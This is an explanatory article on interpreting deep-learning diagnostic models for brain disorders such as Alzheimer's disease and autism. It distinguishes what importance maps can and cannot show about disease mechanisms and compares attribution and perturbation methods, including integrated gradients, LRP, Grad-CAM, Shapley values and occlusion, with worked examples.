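# Interpreting deep-learning diagnostic models in medicine: whether feature importance can reveal disease mechanisms

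## Diagnostic networks and the claims drawn from them

A diagnostic network is a computer model that takes in a medical scan or recording and returns a probability for each possible diagnosis. Researchers have built many for brain disorders, including Alzheimer's disease and autism. Most are deep neural networks, which pass the input through a stack of layers that each do simple arithmetic on the previous layer's output. The network learns its diagnostic rule from examples, and nobody can read that rule from the finished network. Researchers therefore use separate methods to assign each part of the input an importance score, a number for how much that part counted towards the prediction.

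Many people then treat the importance scores as evidence about the disease. If high scores cluster in one brain region, they may take this as a sign that the disease damages that region, that it begins there, or that treatment should target it. These are different conclusions, and a network can diagnose well without supporting any of them.

### From scan to diagnosis

Structural MRI, the most common input, shows anatomy as a three-dimensional image made of small cubes (voxels). Each voxel holds a number for brightness or, after processing, for the amount of grey matter. Functional MRI tracks changes in blood oxygen that accompany brain activity, and researchers often reduce it to a table of correlations between pairs of regions. Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltages from electrodes on the scalp. Each importance score applies to one unit of the input, which may be a voxel, a correlation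 between two regions, or the voltage at one electrode at one moment.

Before deep learning, an expert had to reduce each scan to a few measurements, such as the volume of a particular structure. *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* (Rahman, Calhoun and Plis, 2026) gives skipping this step as a main reason for the field's enthusiasm, because a network that works on nearly raw data might pick up patterns that no expert thought to measure. The hope of finding such patterns is also why people look to importance scores for discoveries.

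Each training example carries a label, the answer the network should learn to give. For Alzheimer's disease, the label is usually a clinical judgement. Böhle, Eitel and colleagues (2019), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation for Explaining Deep Neural Network Decisions*, took their participants from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a large North American research cohort. They classed participants who scored above 0.5 on a standard dementia rating scale as patients and those who scored 0 as controls. Martin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Neuroimaging‐Based Dementia Diagnosis*, trained on a different American collection, where clinicians agree on a diagnosis mainly from clinical, cognitive and functional assessments and do not routinely use imaging. In ADNI, by contrast, the experts draw on all the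 available data. If clinicians look at a scan before making a diagnosis, a network trained on their labels may partly learn their habits of reading scans.

A clinical label is also not the same as the disease process. Chen, Liu and Cheng (2026) point out in *Evolution of deep learning for structural magnetic resonance imaging analysis* that clinical labels describe a syndrome, while biological markers indicate pathology but do not by themselves establish dementia. Labels and markers disagreed for some people in the training data used by Dyrba, Hanzig and colleagues (2021) in *Improving 3D convolutional neural network comprehensibility via interactive visualization of relevance maps*. Of the 189 patients labelled with Alzheimer's dementia, 28 tested negative for amyloid, the protein whose deposits are a hallmark of the disease, and 77 of the 254 healthy controls tested positive.

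Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that set how strongly each layer responds to its input. The training program runs a batch of labelled scans through the network, measures how far the output probabilities are from the labels, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After enough repetitions the network usually fits its training scans well, but a model with so many weights can do this by memorising them. Researchers therefore test it on scans held back from training. Böhle and colleagues trained on 797 scans, used another 100 to decide when to stop, and tested on 172 scans from 30 patients and 30 controls. The network classified 88% of the test scans correctly.

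Most participants in that dataset had more than one scan, and Böhle and colleagues kept all of one person's scans in the same part of the split. Otherwise a network can score well by recognising people. *A hybrid CNN–BiLSTM network with additive attention for automated four-stage classification* (2026) could not take this precaution because its dataset had no patient identifiers and could only be split by image slice. Its own audit found a nearly identical training slice for 91% of the test slices, and it treats its accuracy as an upper bound. For similar reasons, *Artificial Intelligence in Neurology* (2026), a review of clinical evidence, warns against taking reported accuracies near 99% as clinical accuracy unless the study also reports, among other things, a patient-level split and a test on an outside cohort.

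Inspecting the weights works reasonably well for a linear model, because each input feature has one weight whose size and sign give the feature's contribution. The networks that dominate brain imaging are convolutional. A small filter, often three voxels wide in each direction and so made of 27 weights, slides across the brain and applies the same weights everywhere, so no weight in such a layer belongs to a particular region. Later layers combine the outputs of earlier ones, with a nonlinear step in between that typically sets negative values to zero, so the effect of one weight depends on the rest of the scan. In *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging*, Thibeau-Sutre, Collin and colleagues (2023) therefore judge direct inspection of weights sensible for linear models but uninformative for most deep networks. Even a small network has hundreds of thousands of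 weights, and larger ones have many millions.

### The hippocampus on the map

An importance map shows the importance scores for a whole scan at their locations in the scan, so a reader can lay it over the anatomy. It may describe one person or an average over a group, and an individual's map can look quite different from the average. For example, Böhle and colleagues selected two patients whom their network had confidently classified as having Alzheimer's disease. The high scores were mainly in the temporal lobe for one and largely in frontal areas for the other.

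The network of Dyrba and colleagues is a good running example because it was tested unusually thoroughly and its map looks the way a neurologist would expect. They trained it on scans from 663 ADNI participants: the 254 controls, the 189 patients with Alzheimer's dementia, and 220 people with mild cognitive impairment, which often precedes dementia. They merged the last two groups into a single patient class for training. They gave the network each scan as a map of grey matter on a grid of 100 × 100 × 120 voxels, after subtracting the estimated effects of age, sex, head size and scanner strength. The network had about 700,000 weights.

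They then tested it on 1,655 people from three other samples: a later phase of ADNI, an Australian cohort and a German one. The area under the curve for distinguishing dementia patients from controls was between 0.91 and 0.95. This is the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen patient a higher disease score than a randomly chosen control, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. People with mild cognitive impairment were much harder to distinguish from controls, with an area under the curve of about 0.74.

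The researchers drew the map with an attribution method that passes the network's output score back through the layers to the voxels. The average map for patients had its highest scores in and around the medial temporal lobe, especially in the hippocampus, which is essential for forming new memories. In the German sample, smaller hippocampi had higher scores, with a correlation of −0.87. When Martin and colleagues applied eleven methods to newer models, the hippocampus again stood out, along with the fluid-filled ventricles.

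### Four claims

Someone who looks at this map might conclude any of the following, in rising order of ambition.

1. The use claim: the network used the hippocampus to reach its predictions.
2. The difference claim: the hippocampus differs between patients and controls.
3. The cause claim: damage to the hippocampus helps cause the disease.
4. The treatment claim: treating the hippocampus would help the patient.

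The map is direct evidence only about the use claim, and how well it supports that claim depends on the method that produced it. Each claim can be true while the next is false, so moving from one to the next requires further evidence.

A network can use a brain region that does not differ between patients and controls. For example, a disease might shrink the amygdala but not the neighbouring hippocampus. People with large heads tend to have large versions of both, so a small amygdala might mean disease or just a small head. A network could tell which by comparing the two structures. An accurate importance map would then highlight the hippocampus, even though its average size was the same in patients and controls. In practice, according to Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025) in *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, a network often has to judge the volume of one region against the general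 shrinkage that comes with age, which requires context from elsewhere in the brain. Dyrba and colleagues removed the estimated effects of age and head size before training, which reduces the need for such context but probably does not eliminate it.

The difference claim is true in Alzheimer's disease, though the best evidence for it is measured hippocampal volume rather than the map. In the training sample of Dyrba and colleagues, the hippocampus averaged 4,834 cubic millimetres in dementia patients and 6,235 in controls of almost the same age, a gap of more than a fifth. Hippocampal volume alone separated dementia patients from controls about as well as the network did. On the German sample, its balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates for patients and for controls) was slightly higher, at 88.4% against the network's 85.5%.

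The inference also fails in the other direction. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues point out that a classifier may reach its best performance using only a few medial temporal regions, even though others may also be diseased. A blank area on the map is therefore not evidence of healthy tissue.

Even if the difference is real, the cause claim may still be false, because the shrinkage could be a result of the disease rather than a cause of it. This is close to the standard account summarised by Böhle and colleagues, in which protein plaques and tangles are thought to cause cell death, and MRI shows the resulting loss of tissue. Hippocampal damage could still have later effects, and it very plausibly contributes to memory loss, but causing symptoms is different from causing the disease. The scans would look the same whether or not the hippocampus helped start the disease. Böhle and colleagues found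 a correlation between hippocampal volume and importance scores, but stated that they could make no causal claim from their results. Hippocampal shrinkage is also not unique to Alzheimer's disease. *Weakly Supervised MRI-Based Classification of Alzheimer's Disease Using Clinical Pseudo-Labels* (2026) notes that medial temporal shrinkage is not specific enough for a diagnosis from imaging alone.

Finally, even if loss of hippocampal cells does cause a patient's memory to fail, the treatment claim can still be false. By the time the loss shows on a scan, the cells are gone, and a drug that protects them may come too late. *Deep Learning for AD Risk Screening and Progression Prediction* (2026) reports that diagnosis from cognitive decline often comes too late for effective treatment. It also reports that US regulators approved lecanemab and donanemab, which are antibodies against amyloid, for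 mild cognitive impairment and mild Alzheimer's disease in patients with evidence of the underlying protein pathology. Amyloid does not appear on a structural scan, so someone who used the map to look for a drug target would have found the hippocampus instead.

### Who wants which claim, and how often

The claim a reader needs from a map depends on how they want to use it. In *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging*, Munroe, da Silva and colleagues (2024) describe model developers who want to debug a network and catch cases where it is right for the wrong reason. The use claim is enough for them. Clinicians want to verify a prediction before acting on it and to explain it to the patient, so they need the use claim plus some assurance that the highlighted region is a genuine sign of disease. Neuroscientists may want to identify regions involved in how a disease arises,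 which requires the cause claim or something close to it. The treatment claim matters to anyone deciding where to intervene.

The practice is widespread. Rahman and colleagues selected about 409 neuroimaging studies from 2017 to 2025 that applied explanation methods, mostly to networks that were already trained. Alzheimer's disease was the most studied condition, and MRI was the most common type of data. A few techniques account for much of this work. In an earlier survey of medical imaging, Siegel and colleagues counted 42 uses of an explanation method on brain images. Of these, 23 used class activation mapping, a family of methods that draw a coarse map from a late layer of the network.

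Rahman and colleagues also found that studies often defend their maps by intuition or by agreement with earlier findings. This defense is fairly strong for the hippocampus in Alzheimer's disease, because decades of anatomical research support it. It is much weaker where the anatomy is unknown, which is where the maps would be most useful. Dyrba and colleagues suggest using their approach to find distinguishing features for diagnoses that still lack clear clinical criteria, such as telling one type of dementia from another. For those diagnoses, readers would have no well-established brain region to check the map against.

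## Attribution methods

When there is no known anatomy to check a map against, readers must rely on the method that produced it. Most maps of brain data come from attribution methods, which divide a prediction among the input features using the network's gradients or internal activations. These methods measure different things, so two of them can give the same voxel different scores even when both are calculated correctly.

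A small function makes the differences easy to see. Suppose x₁ and x₂ measure how much two brain regions have shrunk, with 0 for no shrinkage, and the disease score is

f(x₁, x₂) = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

A single unit in a network adds up its inputs, adds a constant called the bias (here −1), and sets negative results to zero, a step called a ReLU. Its output, the score, stays at 0 until the combined shrinkage exceeds 1. A patient at (1, 1), with shrinkage of 1 in each region, has a score of 1, and the task is to divide that score between the two regions.

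### Gradients

The simplest importance score is the gradient, ∂f/∂xᵢ, which is the rate at which the output changes when feature i changes slightly and the other features stay fixed. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) used it to map the importance of each pixel in a photograph. One backward pass through the network gives the gradient for every pixel. At (1, 1), both gradients are 1.

A gradient measures how sensitive a model's output is to small changes in its input. Böhle and colleagues say it addresses the question "which change in voxels would change the outcome most?" rather than "what speaks for AD in this particular patient?" The answers differ when the output has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the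 gradient is 0, even though x is the only input and accounts for the whole output. A diagnostic network would behave this way if a hippocampus had already shrunk so far that further loss no longer raised the disease score.

When researchers compute a gradient map for the probability of a diagnosis instead of the raw score behind it, the most confident diagnoses tend to have the faintest maps. With two possible diagnoses, the gradient of the probability p is the gradient of the raw score multiplied by p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but about 0.01 at p = 0.99.

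Gradient times input multiplies each gradient by the feature's value, xᵢ × ∂f/∂xᵢ. In a linear model with no bias, these products add up exactly to the output. For a network, the method assumes that the slope at the patient's scan stays the same down to an input of zero. For example, if a network computes x₁ + x₂ − 1 near (1, 1), each region gets a score of 1 at that point. The scores total 2, twice the output, because the bias of −1 is not assigned to any region. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes a more extreme case, a ReLU unit with a bias of −10. As its input rises past 10, the input's score jumps from 0 to about 10, even though the output is still close to 0.

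SmoothGrad deals with a different problem, the speckled look of raw gradient maps. It adds random noise to the scan, computes the gradient, repeats this n times and averages:

SmoothGradᵢ(x) = (1/n) × Σₖ ∂f(x + noiseₖ)/∂xᵢ

At (0.5, 0.5), where the small function starts to rise, the gradient flips between 0 and 1 with the slightest change in input, and SmoothGrad gives about 0.5. SmoothGrad therefore measures average sensitivity to changes in inputs near the scan. *SmoothGrad* (2017) conjectures that the speckle comes from rapid fluctuations in the gradient, which averaging removes, but allows that the sharper maps may have another cause. Averaging does not help where the output has levelled off, unless the noise is large enough to reach the sloping part of the function.

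### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues solved the flatness problem by collecting gradients along the whole route from a baseline x′ to the scan x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In practice, a program blends the baseline and the scan in gradually changing proportions, computes the gradient for each blend, averages the gradients, and multiplies the average by the difference between scan and baseline. For the small function with baseline (0, 0), the blends run diagonally from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The gradient is 0 for the first half and 1 for the second, so its average is 0.5 and each region gets 0.5.

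These scores add up to the output, and this holds for any baseline in the following sense:

Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = f(x) − f(x′)

This property, called completeness, gives the size and sign of a score their meaning, according to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023). A score of 0.3 accounts for 0.3 units of the gap between the model's output for the patient and its output for the baseline. A computer can average over only finitely many blends, so the scores add up to this gap only approximately. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 blends usually bring the sum within 5% of the gap, and they advise checking this each time.

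Integrated gradients divides among the features the difference between the network's outputs for the input and the baseline. It assumes that the baseline is a sensible point of comparison and that the network behaves reasonably on blends of the two, which may look like no scan it has processed. Sundararajan and colleagues also proved that, among all methods that follow a single path from baseline to input, only the straight line always gives equal scores to features that play identical roles. This is a good reason to choose the straight line if one has already decided to use a path. However, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that such proofs fix the class of methods in advance, so they do not make integrated gradients free of assumptions.

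### DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation

DeepLIFT, by Shrikumar and colleagues, also explains a difference from a baseline, but it needs only one backward pass. The program runs the network on the baseline and the scan and records how much each unit changes. It then works backwards, dividing each unit's change among its inputs. In a weighted sum, each input's share is its weight times its change. If the unit applies a ReLU, the program scales those shares by the ratio of the change in the ReLU's output to the change in its input.

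In the small function, the sum before the ReLU rises from −1 at the baseline to 1 for the patient, and each region contributes 1 to this change of 2. The output after the ReLU rises from 0 to 1, a change of 1. The ratio of the output change to the input change is 1/2, so each region gets 0.5, as with integrated gradients.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output itself. It treats the score as a quantity called relevance and passes it back through the layers, keeping the total constant. Dyrba and colleagues drew their hippocampus map this way. If zᵢⱼ is the input that unit i sent to unit j (its activation times the connecting weight), the basic rule is

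Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) × Rⱼ

LRP divides the output among the features that produced it. The user doesn't choose a baseline, although under this rule a feature with the value 0 always gets a score of 0. On the small function, the rule gives each region 0.5 if the denominator leaves out the bias. If the bias is counted as a contributor, it gets −1 and each region gets 1, the same as with gradient times input. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) showed that LRP reduces to gradient times input whenever all the network's activations are piecewise linear, as ReLUs are. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues note that this calls the basic method's usefulness into question.

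The basic rule also becomes unstable when positive and negative inputs nearly cancel. If a unit with a relevance of 1 receives +3 and −2.9, the denominator is 0.1 and the scores are 30 and −29. The epsilon rule prevents this by moving the denominator away from zero:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ zᵢⱼ / (Σₖ zₖⱼ + ε × sign(Σₖ zₖⱼ)) × Rⱼ

With ε = 0.1 the scores fall to 15 and −14.5. They now add up to 0.5, so half of the relevance has disappeared.

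The alpha-beta rule keeps the total constant by treating positive and negative inputs separately:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (α × zᵢⱼ⁺ / Σₖ zₖⱼ⁺ − β × zᵢⱼ⁻ / Σₖ zₖⱼ⁻) × Rⱼ, with α = 1 + β

Suppose a unit with a relevance of 2 receives contributions of +3 and −1 from two inputs. With β = 0, the inputs' scores are 2 and 0, and with β = 1 they are 4 and −2. Böhle and colleagues mainly used β = 0, which shows only evidence in favour of Alzheimer's disease. They argued that higher values might suppress small diseased structures surrounded by tissue that the network scores as healthy. The argument is reasonable for early disease, but their main maps show no evidence against Alzheimer's because setting β = 0 removes it.

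DeepLIFT and LRP share a weakness that Sundararajan and colleagues identified: the scores can depend on how the network arranges its arithmetic. For inputs of zero or more, these two functions always give the same output:

- max(0, x₁ − 1 − x₂)
- max(0, max(0, x₁ − 1) − x₂)

Consider two networks that compute the same function of two inputs. At (3, 1) with baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients attributes 1.5 to the first input and −0.5 to the second in both networks. DeepLIFT gives the same values for the first network but 2 and −1 for the second. Two training runs could in principle produce such a pair, and their DeepLIFT maps would then differ even though the networks made identical predictions for every patient.

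### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM, the most widely used class activation mapping method, works on a late layer of a convolutional network. This layer outputs a stack of small images, called channels, each showing where one learned pattern occurs in the scan. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes the calculation in three steps.

1. Compute the gradient of the disease score with respect to every position u in every channel Aₖ.
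2. Average the gradients within each channel to get one weight for it, wₖ.
3. Add up the weighted channels and set negative values to zero: map(u) = max(0, Σₖ wₖAₖ(u)).

A program then enlarges the result to the size of the scan. The map shows where the late-layer patterns that favour this diagnosis occur. This interpretation assumes that a position in the late layer still corresponds to the same place in the brain, and that one average weight describes a channel's effect at every position. The third step removes evidence against the diagnosis.

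An enlarged Grad-CAM map can look smoother and more anatomical than the calculation justifies. The network of Böhle and colleagues has three pooling steps before its last convolution. Each step keeps only the largest value in each small block, and together they shrink the scan by a factor of about 12 in each direction. With one-millimetre voxels, one cell of a Grad-CAM map from the last convolution would cover a cube about 12 millimetres wide, roughly the width of the hippocampus.

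Some networks combine the features of interest before the late layers. In *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models*, Šarčević and Frid (2026) trained a network to detect depression from 19 electrodes, with filters that combine all of them. Grad-CAM could show which moments mattered but not which electrodes, so they added gradient times input to score the electrodes. The resulting "Grad-CAM" ranking agreed closely with the one from integrated gradients, presumably in part because both use input gradients.

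### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Applied to a scan, the calculation starts from the baseline and switches the features one at a time to the patient's values, recording how much each switch changes the output. It does this for every possible order and averages the changes. Grouping the orders by the set S of features already switched, out of N features in all, gives

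φᵢ = Σ over S of [|S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N!] × [f(S with i) − f(S)]

In the small function, the first region to switch changes nothing and the second adds 1, so each region averages 0.5 across the two orders. The scores again add up to the difference from the baseline. The method assumes that the network's output is meaningful for inputs that combine some of the patient's features with the baseline's values for the rest.

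Shapley values and integrated gradients can assign very different importance to the same features. Suppose x₁ and x₂ measure how much two regions have shrunk, the disease score is min(x₁, x₂), and a patient has x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3. Integrated gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) assigns the whole score to the first region and nothing to the second, which has shrunk more, because only changes in the smaller value affect the output along the path from the baseline. Shapley values assign 0.5 to each region. Sundararajan and colleagues, who used this function to compare the methods, consider it somewhat subjective to prefer one answer.

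Exact Shapley values are out of reach for a brain scan, since the number of sets doubles with each added feature. One shortcut, DeepSHAP, applies DeepLIFT's rules with many baselines and averages the results. Another, known as GradientSHAP or expected gradients, draws baselines from the training data and averages over them and over random points on the route:

EGᵢ(x) = average over x′ and α of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ

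Expected gradients averages integrated gradients over many baselines. Like integrated gradients, it can differ from Shapley values when features interact. For min(x₁, x₂) with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 2 and the single baseline (0, 0), it attributes 1 to x₁ and 0 to x₂, whereas the Shapley values are 0.5 each. Papers that report "SHAP values" for a deep network may therefore be reporting something rather different from Shapley values.

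### What the baseline stands for

Integrated gradients gives the same patient, at (1, 1) in the small function, quite different scores depending on the baseline. This choice is easy to overlook because it is often a single setting in a software package.

| Baseline | Output at baseline | Score for x₁ | Score for x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (0.5, 0) | 0 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
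| (2, 2) | 3 | −1 | −1 |

All of these attributions are correct, but each compares the patient with a different baseline. If the baseline is someone whose first region has shrunk just as much, only the second region explains the patient's higher score. If it is someone in worse condition, both regions count in the patient's favour. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the output at the baseline is near zero, but the first three baselines all pass that test. They also say the baseline should convey a complete absence of signal, and suggest a black image for networks that recognise objects in photographs.

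A baseline that represents absence is harder to define for a brain image. A grey matter map of all zeros represents a brain with no grey matter. If researchers have standardised each voxel across participants (subtracted the mean and divided by the standard deviation), all zeros instead represents the average participant, and that average includes patients if the sample does. EEG is easier because filtered voltages average close to zero, so a flat line roughly means no signal. Šarčević and Frid compared a zero baseline with an alternative and found that the ranking of electrodes changed little.

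A zero baseline causes a worse problem for diseases that destroy tissue, because integrated gradients multiplies by xᵢ − x′ᵢ. A voxel whose grey matter has completely gone therefore scores exactly 0, however strongly the network responds to the loss. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (Geiger, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes the same failure in pressure recordings from the oesophagus, where the absence of normal pressure waves indicates disease. It proposes using a generative model to produce a healthy version of the patient's own scan as the baseline.

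One test of baselines used images in which the diseased area had a known outline, and measured how much of the total attribution score fell outside it (lower is better). For brain MRI, the share was 65% with a zero baseline, 81% with a blurred copy of the scan, 75% with random training scans and 60 to 62% with generated healthy versions of the scan. The average of the healthy scans did poorly, at 83%, though it might do better in studies that first align every brain to a common template. On chest X-rays, zero (92%) was worse than blurring (87%), so no simple baseline was best throughout.

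These results are less conclusive than they look, because a network may use information outside the outline, as Geiger and colleagues acknowledge. The generated baseline also partly determines the result, because any voxel that the generator leaves unchanged gets a score of 0, even if the network relies on it. For example, the map would not show a scanner artefact that the network used if the generator had preserved it. The only warning would be that the "healthy" version still had a high disease score, so researchers who use this method should report that score.

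In *Pretraining is All You Need*, Mahler, Wang and colleagues (2023) in Tübingen trained a network called METAFormer on functional MRI from 406 autistic people and 476 controls, reaching an accuracy of 83.7%. Its input consists of correlations between brain regions under three different ways of dividing up the brain, the coarsest of which has 116 regions and so 6,670 correlations. In a later study of this network, *Extracting Interpretable Brain Biomarkers from Deep Learning Models Trained on rs-fMRI Data*, the group compared several attribution methods and preferred DeepLIFT, with an unusual baseline of −1 for every feature.

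METAFormer receives standardised correlations, so a baseline of 0 is an average value and a baseline of −1 is one standard deviation below average. If the inputs were raw correlations, a baseline of −1 for every pair of regions would be impossible. Three regions cannot all be perfectly opposed to one another, because if A is the opposite of B and B is the opposite of C, then A and C move together. A raw value of 0 would be possible for any one pair, but it would mean that the two regions' activity is uncorrelated, which is a finding about the brain and not missing data.

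The choice of baseline can reverse the sign of a score. A connection with a standardised value of −0.5 is below a baseline of 0 but above a baseline of −1, so if the network responds to it roughly linearly, the connection counts towards autism with one baseline and against it with the other. The network may also treat a zero as a gap to fill from the other connections, because Mahler and colleagues first trained it to fill in missing values by setting a random 10% of the features to 0.

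The researchers chose a baseline of −1 by testing how well the scores predicted the change in METAFormer's output when they altered the input substantially, and how little the scores moved when they altered it slightly. Both tests are sensible, but −1 was the lowest value they tried, so a lower one might have done better. Neither test concerns what the baseline means. The resulting map explains why the network scores a person differently from an imaginary brain in which every connection is unusually low. A clinician would probably prefer a comparison with a typical person without autism.

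*Contrastive self-supervised learning for neurodegenerative disorder classification* used the average scan of cognitively normal people as its baseline. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) draws its baselines from the dataset because resting brain activity is rarely flat. This avoids comparing scans with an artificial brain, but if half the dataset comes from patients, so will about half the baselines. Šarčević and Frid used 40 random training recordings as baselines for DeepSHAP, and its electrode rankings differed markedly from those of their other methods. They attribute the difference to the methods' different assumptions, which may include the mixed baseline.

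### One patient or a group, signed or absolute

All the methods above score one scan at a time, so researchers have to combine the individual maps to get a group average. *Generating MRI‐Derived CSF Proxy‐Markers to Predict and Visualize Alzheimer's Disease Progression*, for example, smoothed each person's map and rescaled it to run from 0 to 1 before the group analysis. Rescaling stops a few people with large scores from dominating the average, but the scores no longer satisfy completeness. It also gives patients for whom the network's output barely differed from the baseline output the same weight as patients classified with high confidence.

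Böhle and colleagues found that a brain region's total relevance score largely reflected its size, so they also divided the score by the number of voxels. They compared patients with the average healthy control as well, because controls' maps also show some relevance for Alzheimer's disease. Their networks typically gave controls a disease score between 0 and 0.5, and LRP distributes whatever score there is across the voxels. A region that is bright in the patients' average map may therefore be almost as bright in the controls' map.

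The sign of an attribution score is easy to misread. With integrated gradients, a positive score means that the feature's difference from the baseline raised the disease score, whether the feature was above or below the baseline. Suppose a hippocampal voxel has a grey matter value of 0.3, the healthy baseline is 0.6, and the disease score falls by 2 for each unit increase in grey matter. The plain gradient is −2, but integrated gradients gives (0.3 − 0.6) × (−2) = +0.6. The signs differ, but both results mean that tissue loss raises the disease score.

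Many studies discard the sign of attribution scores. Šarčević and Frid took absolute values before averaging over time, people and training runs. *Stochastic Optimal Control for Continuous-Time fMRI Representation Learning* (2025) did so before ranking brain regions for schizophrenia, and *Explainable 3D vision transformer framework for detecting brain anomalies*, a study of Parkinson's disease, averaged squared scores, which has a similar effect. Discarding the sign keeps positive and negative scores from cancelling out. If a region scores +0.4 in one patient and −0.4 in another, the signed average is 0, even though the region mattered to both predictions.

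Averaging absolute values has the opposite fault, because random fluctuations no longer cancel. If a feature's scores follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, their signed average is near 0, but the average of their absolute values is about 0.08, and adding more patients does not reduce it. Absolute scores also cannot distinguish a region that pushed predictions towards disease from one that pushed them towards health. In the depression study, DeepSHAP gave the right temporal electrode T4 a high absolute score in both patients and controls, but this does not show whether the electrode's signal counted for depression, against it, or for it in some people and against it in others.

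## Perturbation methods

Perturbation methods alter part of the input, run the network again and record how much the output changes. Unlike most attribution methods, they don't need access to the network's weights, and clinicians can easily understand the result, which is how much the disease score falls when a region is removed. Most of the difficulties come from deciding how to represent the region's absence.

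### Occlusion and permutation

Occlusion covers one patch of a scan at a time. Munroe and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. Run the network on the intact scan and note the probability of the diagnosis.
2. Overwrite a small block of voxels with a fixed value and run the network again.
3. Assign the change in probability to the block's location.
4. Move the block and repeat until it has covered the whole brain.

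In *ICAM-Reg*, Bass, da Silva and colleagues (2023) covered part of each scan with a block 10 voxels wide, which they moved 5 voxels at a time. For their scans of 128 × 160 × 128 voxels, this takes more than 17,000 runs of the network per person. The map also depends on the size of the block and the value that fills it. A small block leaves most of the hippocampus visible, while a large one also covers neighbouring regions. The team filled their blocks with 0, which was mid-grey rather than black because they had scaled brightness to run from −1 to 1.

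A related method, LIME, switches off many random combinations of regions and fits a linear model that predicts the network's output from which regions were left on. Each region's coefficient is its importance score.

Permutation importance applies to a group of patients and suits tables of measurements, such as regional brain volumes. A program takes one column, say left hippocampal volume, shuffles its values among the participants, and leaves the other columns alone. The score for column j is

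importanceⱼ = accuracy on the original data − accuracy with column j shuffled

If shuffling a feature's values among people lowers a model's accuracy from 88% to 80%, the feature's importance score is 8 percentage points. The shuffled values all come from real people, so researchers don't have to choose a fill value.

### Two regions with the same signal

Suppose x₁ and x₂ measure how much the left and right hippocampus have shrunk, and the disease score is f(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁, x₂). A patient at (1, 1) has a score of 1. Setting either input to 0 leaves the score at 1, while setting both to 0 lowers it to 0. Occluding one input at a time therefore gives each hippocampus an importance of 0, even though both carry the signal and nothing else contributes to the score.

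Alzheimer's disease typically shrinks both hippocampi. If a network responds to shrinkage on either side, covering one hippocampus may barely change its output, because the other is still visible. An occlusion map could therefore easily be blank at the best-known site of the disease. Permutation has the same problem, because shuffling the left hippocampal volumes lowers accuracy only slightly while the right volumes are intact.

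Redundancy can also appear in a network that adds up its evidence. Suppose the raw disease score starts at −2, each shrunken hippocampus adds 4, and a logistic function converts the total to a probability. With both hippocampi visible, the probability is 0.998. Covering one lowers it to 0.88, and covering both lowers it to 0.12. Each hippocampus therefore seems to contribute about 0.12, although together they contribute 0.88. Measuring changes in the raw score solves this problem, since covering either hippocampus lowers the score by 4, but it does not help when the network takes the maximum of its evidence instead of the sum.

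Removing regions in groups would reveal the redundancy, but the number of groups grows quickly. A brain divided into 116 regions has over 250,000 groups of three. Covering each region together with its mirror image on the other side is a sensible start and takes little computation. In the example of the maximum, each hippocampus has a Shapley value of 0.5.

Bass and colleagues found that layer-wise relevance propagation produced lopsided maps of Alzheimer's disease, and they suggested that methods applied after training may fail to capture redundant features. The network may instead have learned to rely mainly on one side of the brain, in which case a lopsided map would be correct.

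### Inputs that resemble no real scan

A brain scan with a blank cube in the temporal lobe is unlike anything in the training data. Training shapes the network's output only for scans similar to the training set, so a changed prediction may reflect the unfamiliar cube rather than the lost information. The cube can also look like disease, because zeros on a grey matter map mean lost tissue. Covering a healthy hippocampus may therefore raise the disease score.

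Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, showed how large the effect of novelty can be. Their network classified 76.68% of a large set of photographs correctly, but only 0.5% after they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with a constant value. Networks trained from scratch on photographs degraded in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the useful information was therefore still there, and the original network failed mainly because the images were unfamiliar. Covering one small block changes an image much less, but the drop in probability alone does not show how much novelty contributed to it.

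One remedy is infilling, in which a generative model fills the removed region with plausible tissue. The scan looks normal again, but the region's importance score now depends on the generator. If the generator was trained on patients as well as controls, it may generate a shrunken left hippocampus when the right one is shrunken. This restores the disease signal, so the left hippocampus scores close to 0. A generator trained only on healthy scans is more likely to generate healthy tissue, in which case the test compares the original region with a healthy one.

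The swap test, which Munroe and colleagues also describe, uses real tissue instead. It pastes a patch of the patient's scan into the scans of several healthy people and averages the change in the output. The edges of the patch may not match the surrounding tissue. But the test does work for the maximum, because pasting either shrunken hippocampus into a healthy brain raises the score from 0 to 1.

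Permutation can produce strange inputs too, such as a person with a very large left hippocampus and a tiny right one. Shuffling only among similar patients, for example those matched on age, head size and right hippocampal volume, avoids such combinations. But the closer the match, the less the left volume changes when shuffled. The score then measures only what the left volume adds to the matched variables, which may be almost nothing. Close matching also needs many patients, and most brain studies have only a few hundred.

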